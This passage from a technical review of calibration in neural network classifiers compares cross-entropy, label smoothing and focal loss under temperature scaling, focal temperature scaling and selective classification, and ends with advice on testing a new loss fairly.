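| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 (2.51) | 2.72 → 2.54 (0.96) | 2.93 → 2.71 (0.95) | 3.00 → 1.39 (0.76) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 (2.19) | 2.27 → 1.37 (1.04) | 8.07 → 3.92 (1.24) | 2.34 → 2.14 (0.97) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 (4.18) | 5.85 → 5.22 (1.06) | 13.31 → 2.71 (1.48) | 3.82 → 3.77 (0.89) |

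Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before scaling and the lowest on three of the four afterwards. Some of its leads were negligible, such as 0.02 points over label smoothing on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where its lead was clearer, label smoothing had already brought average confidence close to accuracy, so the best temperature was near 1 and scaling changed almost nothing. The label-smoothed network was still overconfident on its uncertain predictions, and no single temperature could correct that without making its other predictions underconfident.

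Wang, Feng and Zhang attribute this to lost information about which examples are hard. Networks usually learn easy examples first. While the network is still fitting hard examples, the penalty holds down the logits of easy ones, until the two groups have similar logits. To check this, they recorded the epoch from which the network always classified each training example correctly. With cross-entropy, the examples' largest logits covered a wide range and partly separated those learned early from those learned late. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty squeezed these logits into a narrow range with little separation. This resembles the tight clusters that Müller and colleagues found in the features of networks trained with label smoothing.

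However, a high ECE after temperature scaling does not by itself prove that information is missing. Wang, Feng and Zhang also tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, this reduced label smoothing's ECE to 0.94 points, close to cross-entropy's 0.74, so most of the error left by temperature scaling was correctable. NLL is better evidence of missing information because it also reflects how well the predictions separate the classes. After temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, NLL was 0.294 for cross-entropy and 0.366 for label smoothing, although their accuracies differed by less than half a point.

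They also chose the strength of each penalty that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before scaling, which makes the penalties look better before scaling and can make them look worse afterwards. On CIFAR-10 they used focal loss with γ = 3, although γ = 1 had an ECE of 0.84 points after scaling, slightly below cross-entropy's. On 20 Newsgroups they used γ = 5, which cut accuracy from 72.85% to 59.17%, so few people would use that model even if it were well calibrated.

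Wang, Feng and Zhang reasoned that if lowering confidence does harm, raising it might help, so they proposed training on the whole dataset with the inverse focal loss, which AdaFocal uses only for underconfident bins. As expected, this loss usually raised ECE before temperature scaling. After scaling, it did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but cross-entropy remained a good choice on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on 20 Newsgroups. With histogram binning, the inverse loss kept its advantage only on CIFAR-100. These results don't support a general rule that more overconfidence during training is better.

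### Scaled results that favour focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues found a lower scaled ECE with focal loss than with cross-entropy on several image datasets. Komisarenko and Kull repeated much of that comparison with five training runs per loss. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal γ = 3 | NLL, cross-entropy | NLL, focal γ = 3 | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, focal γ = 3 |
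|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 1.48 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.01 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 77.6% | 77.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.57 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.04 | 49.9% | 51.6% |

Focal loss was better on the two datasets with many classes and worse on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result is hard to dismiss, because focal loss had the lower NLL despite slightly lower accuracy, and the difference was several times the variation between runs. AdaFocal did less well in the same experiments, with an ECE of 2.96 points on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling, about the same as cross-entropy. Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce its published ECE, even after corresponding with its developers.

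Wang and Zhang (2024) made a broader comparison in *Calibration Bottleneck*. They call a model more "calibratable" if its calibration error is lower after a given correction. They trained two networks on each of four image datasets, which gives eight comparisons with ordinary cross-entropy training. The table counts how often each alternative had a lower average error than cross-entropy after temperature scaling.

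| Loss | Lower ECE than cross-entropy | Lower NLL than cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| MMCE | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Brier loss | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Label smoothing | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy only on CIFAR-100, where the difference was large for both networks (1.19 against 2.61 points, and 1.13 against 2.73). Label smoothing was worse than cross-entropy in every comparison, on both measures. Wang, Feng and Zhang's objection is therefore well supported for label smoothing, but focal loss can still help after scaling on some tasks.

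Weight decay may explain part of the disagreement about focal loss. As Wang and Zhang increased it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ECE before scaling first fell and then rose, but ECE after scaling kept rising. In their main comparison, stronger weight decay raised ECE after scaling on CIFAR-100 from 2.61 to 4.60 points, even though it improved accuracy from 73.8% to 77.3%. Komisarenko and Kull used a weight decay of 0.0005, five times the value that Wang, Feng and Zhang used, so Komisarenko and Kull's cross-entropy networks may have been unusually hard to correct with a temperature. Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, since focal loss also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 in Wang and Zhang's ordinary training.

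Other training choices can matter as much as the loss. Wang and Zhang found that the top few layers of a network added little accuracy but made its predictions much harder to calibrate. They kept cross-entropy but froze the layers one group at a time during training, starting from the top. For the first network on CIFAR-100, this lowered ECE after temperature scaling from 2.61 to 0.93 points and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.5%. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that training on blends of two examples and their labels usually makes a model harder to calibrate.

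None of these experiments used a fine-tuned transformer. Desai and Durrett did apply temperature scaling to encoders fine-tuned with label smoothing, but the strange increases in ECE that followed make those results weak evidence.

### Focal temperature scaling

Focal loss's advantage on datasets with many classes may have a theoretical explanation. The transformation Ψ, which recovers the true probabilities from the focal minimiser, is close to temperature scaling only when there are two classes. With more classes, focal training may shift the probabilities in a useful way that a fitted temperature cannot match.

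Komisarenko and Kull used this difference to develop another correction, focal temperature scaling. It divides the logits by T, applies the softmax and then applies Ψ, with a γ that need not match the one used in training. Both T and γ are fitted on held-out data. If γ is negative, Ψ lowers confidence instead of raising it. The method can be used with any training loss. The table gives the ECE after each correction.

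| Dataset | Cross-entropy, ordinary scaling | Cross-entropy, focal scaling | Focal γ = 3, ordinary scaling | Focal γ = 3, focal scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.01 | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.57 | 3.66 | 2.21 | 1.63 |

The extra parameter requires no retraining, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet it removed about half of the ECE gap between the cross-entropy network and the focal network with ordinary scaling. The best γ in both cases was −0.5, the lowest value Komisarenko and Kull tried, so a wider search might have removed more of the gap.

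Focal temperature scaling closed little of the NLL gap between the cross-entropy and focal networks. It lowered the cross-entropy network's NLL from 0.88 to 0.86 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.21 to 2.19 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.81 and 2.04 for the focal network. In these two experiments, focal training seems to have produced predictions that separated the classes better, an improvement that neither correction could reproduce after training.

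For a two-class task such as sentiment analysis, the method should therefore add almost nothing to ordinary temperature scaling. The reported gains also depend on the criterion used to choose the parameters. Komisarenko and Kull chose those that minimised validation ECE, which gave a test ECE about 20% lower on average than minimising NLL did.

### Ranking predictions for selective classification

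In selective classification, a classifier keeps only the predictions above a confidence threshold, as at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually increases risk too. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off.

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change this curve, because it preserves the order of the confidences. With more classes, it can occasionally swap two predictions. Suppose the top logit in one three-class prediction leads the second by 1 and the third by a very wide margin, while the top logit in another prediction leads both others by 1.6. The first prediction has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.73 versus 0.71) but the lower confidence at T = 0.5 (0.88 versus 0.92). *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser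 and Papernot, 2025) reports that such swaps have little effect in practice. It compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one, and concludes that corrections which keep the order do little to close the gap. A summary of the same work in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) adds that only corrections which can reorder predictions, for example by using the input's features, reduced the ranking error.

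Temperature scaling therefore cannot repair the damage a loss does to the ranking. Xia and colleagues found that label smoothing consistently damages it. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet from scratch, changing only the smoothing strength α. Smoothing slightly improved accuracy when the networks had to classify every image, but it raised the error rate when they could reject uncertain ones. To keep the error rate among accepted images at or below 1%, every smoothed network had to reject almost all images.

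They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted each network's most confident 10% of predictions, or about 9,090 images.

| α | ResNet-50: wrong photographs | ResNet-50: wrong sketches | ResNet-50: selective risk | Vision transformer: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
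| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

At α = 0.1, the usual value, the ResNet-50 made nearly three times as many mistakes on the images it predicted with the highest confidence. Most of the extra mistakes were on sketches, which the training data did not include.

Xia and colleagues explain the effect by subtracting the gradient of cross-entropy from that of label smoothing. If η_k is the true probability of class k, the difference for that class's logit is

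$$\alpha\Bigl(\eta_k - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

When k is the class that the network predicts, η_k is the probability that the prediction is right. Suppose two predictions have the same confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 40%. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, smoothing adds a downward push of about 0.095 to the top logit of the reliable prediction and 0.040 to that of the unreliable one. The reliable prediction therefore loses more confidence and ends up ranked below the unreliable one.

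The minimum of the smoothed loss keeps every probability in its true order, but Xia and colleagues argue that a network reaches this minimum only on inputs it has fitted well, and that the damage occurs on other inputs. Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. Among test images with the same confidence, networks trained with label smoothing had larger top logits on their mistakes than on their correct predictions, whereas with cross-entropy the top logits were about equal.

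That leftover difference makes a remedy possible. Logit normalisation, which Xia and colleagues took from earlier work by Cattelan and Silva, ranks predictions by

$$\max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z \rVert_p}$$

where z̄ is the average logit and the denominator is the p-norm, a measure of the overall size of the logit vector. They chose p between 1 and 8 on validation data. Among predictions with equal softmax confidence, the score is generally lower when the top logit is larger, so it moves the smoothed network's mistakes down the ranking. It brought the smoothed networks close to the cross-entropy ones and hardly changed the latter. The score is not a probability, though, and someone who needs one would have to fit a further conversion.

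There is less evidence for text. Xia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on IMDb reviews, and smoothing again worsened the risk-coverage curve while improving accuracy. But they used α = 0.6, which sets a target of only 0.70 for the true class. Their closest experiment to fine-tuning used a street-scene segmentation network that started from ImageNet weights, and smoothing harmed its ranking too. Smoothing did less harm on small tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks fitted the data better. It might also do less harm to a pre-trained encoder on an easy task, but they did not test one.

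### Where scaling is weak or unavailable

The need for held-out labelled data is rarely a serious obstacle to temperature scaling because, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, a single parameter is unlikely to overfit. Wang, Feng and Zhang got a low ECE for cross-entropy networks with small validation sets. A method that works during training is more clearly useful when every labelled example has to go into training. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) proposes a method that needs no held-out calibration data, which changes how the network is optimised and can use cross-entropy or a calibration loss.

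When held-out data is available to fit a temperature, a calibration loss may offer little beyond convenience. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) found that temperature scaling matched the calibration of one version of its own loss without changing segmentation quality. The paper suggests that the loss may still help when miscalibration varies across an image, because a single temperature cannot correct for that variation.

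Text classifiers have a similar problem when their data comes from several sources. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) fits one temperature on data pooled from all sources, plus a second for each question type. It warns that this cannot correct both an overconfident source and an underconfident one that share a question type, so it reports results for each source separately. A separate temperature for each source would help only if the system knows where a new input comes from and has labelled examples from that source.

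Domain shift is the most common difficulty, because a temperature fitted in-domain can be far too low for unfamiliar data. On HellaSWAG, label smoothing improved the calibration of Desai and Durrett's BERT where a fitted temperature did not, but it also made the model underconfident in-domain. Raising the temperature of the cross-entropy model might have had the same two effects. A lower ECE under shift also doesn't mean that confidence separates correct predictions from mistakes any better. In the experiment with sketches, the model trained with label smoothing had far more mistakes on unfamiliar images among its most confident predictions.

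### Testing a new loss fairly

The baseline for a new loss should be cross-entropy with a fitted temperature. Each loss needs its own search over weight decay, the number of epochs and any strength setting such as α or γ. That search should use validation NLL after scaling, because choosing by unscaled ECE favours the setting whose effect is most like temperature scaling. The search should not use test data.

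A comparison of losses should include accuracy, ECE and NLL before and after scaling, along with the fitted temperature. If one loss gives lower NLL than another after scaling, at the same accuracy, it has improved the probabilities in a way that a single temperature could not. The comparison should also include risk at several levels of coverage, because neither ECE nor the temperature shows whether a loss has made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones.

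For tests on out-of-domain data, the temperature should be fitted on in-domain examples, as it usually would be in practice. It would also help to compare the new loss with a second baseline, a cross-entropy model whose temperature is raised until its average in-domain confidence matches that of the model trained with the new loss. If this baseline does equally well out of domain, the new loss has helped only by lowering confidence. All of these comparisons need several training runs. In Wang, Feng and Zhang's experiments, ECE after temperature scaling typically varied by 0.2 points or more between runs with the same loss, which is as large as some of the differences between losses.
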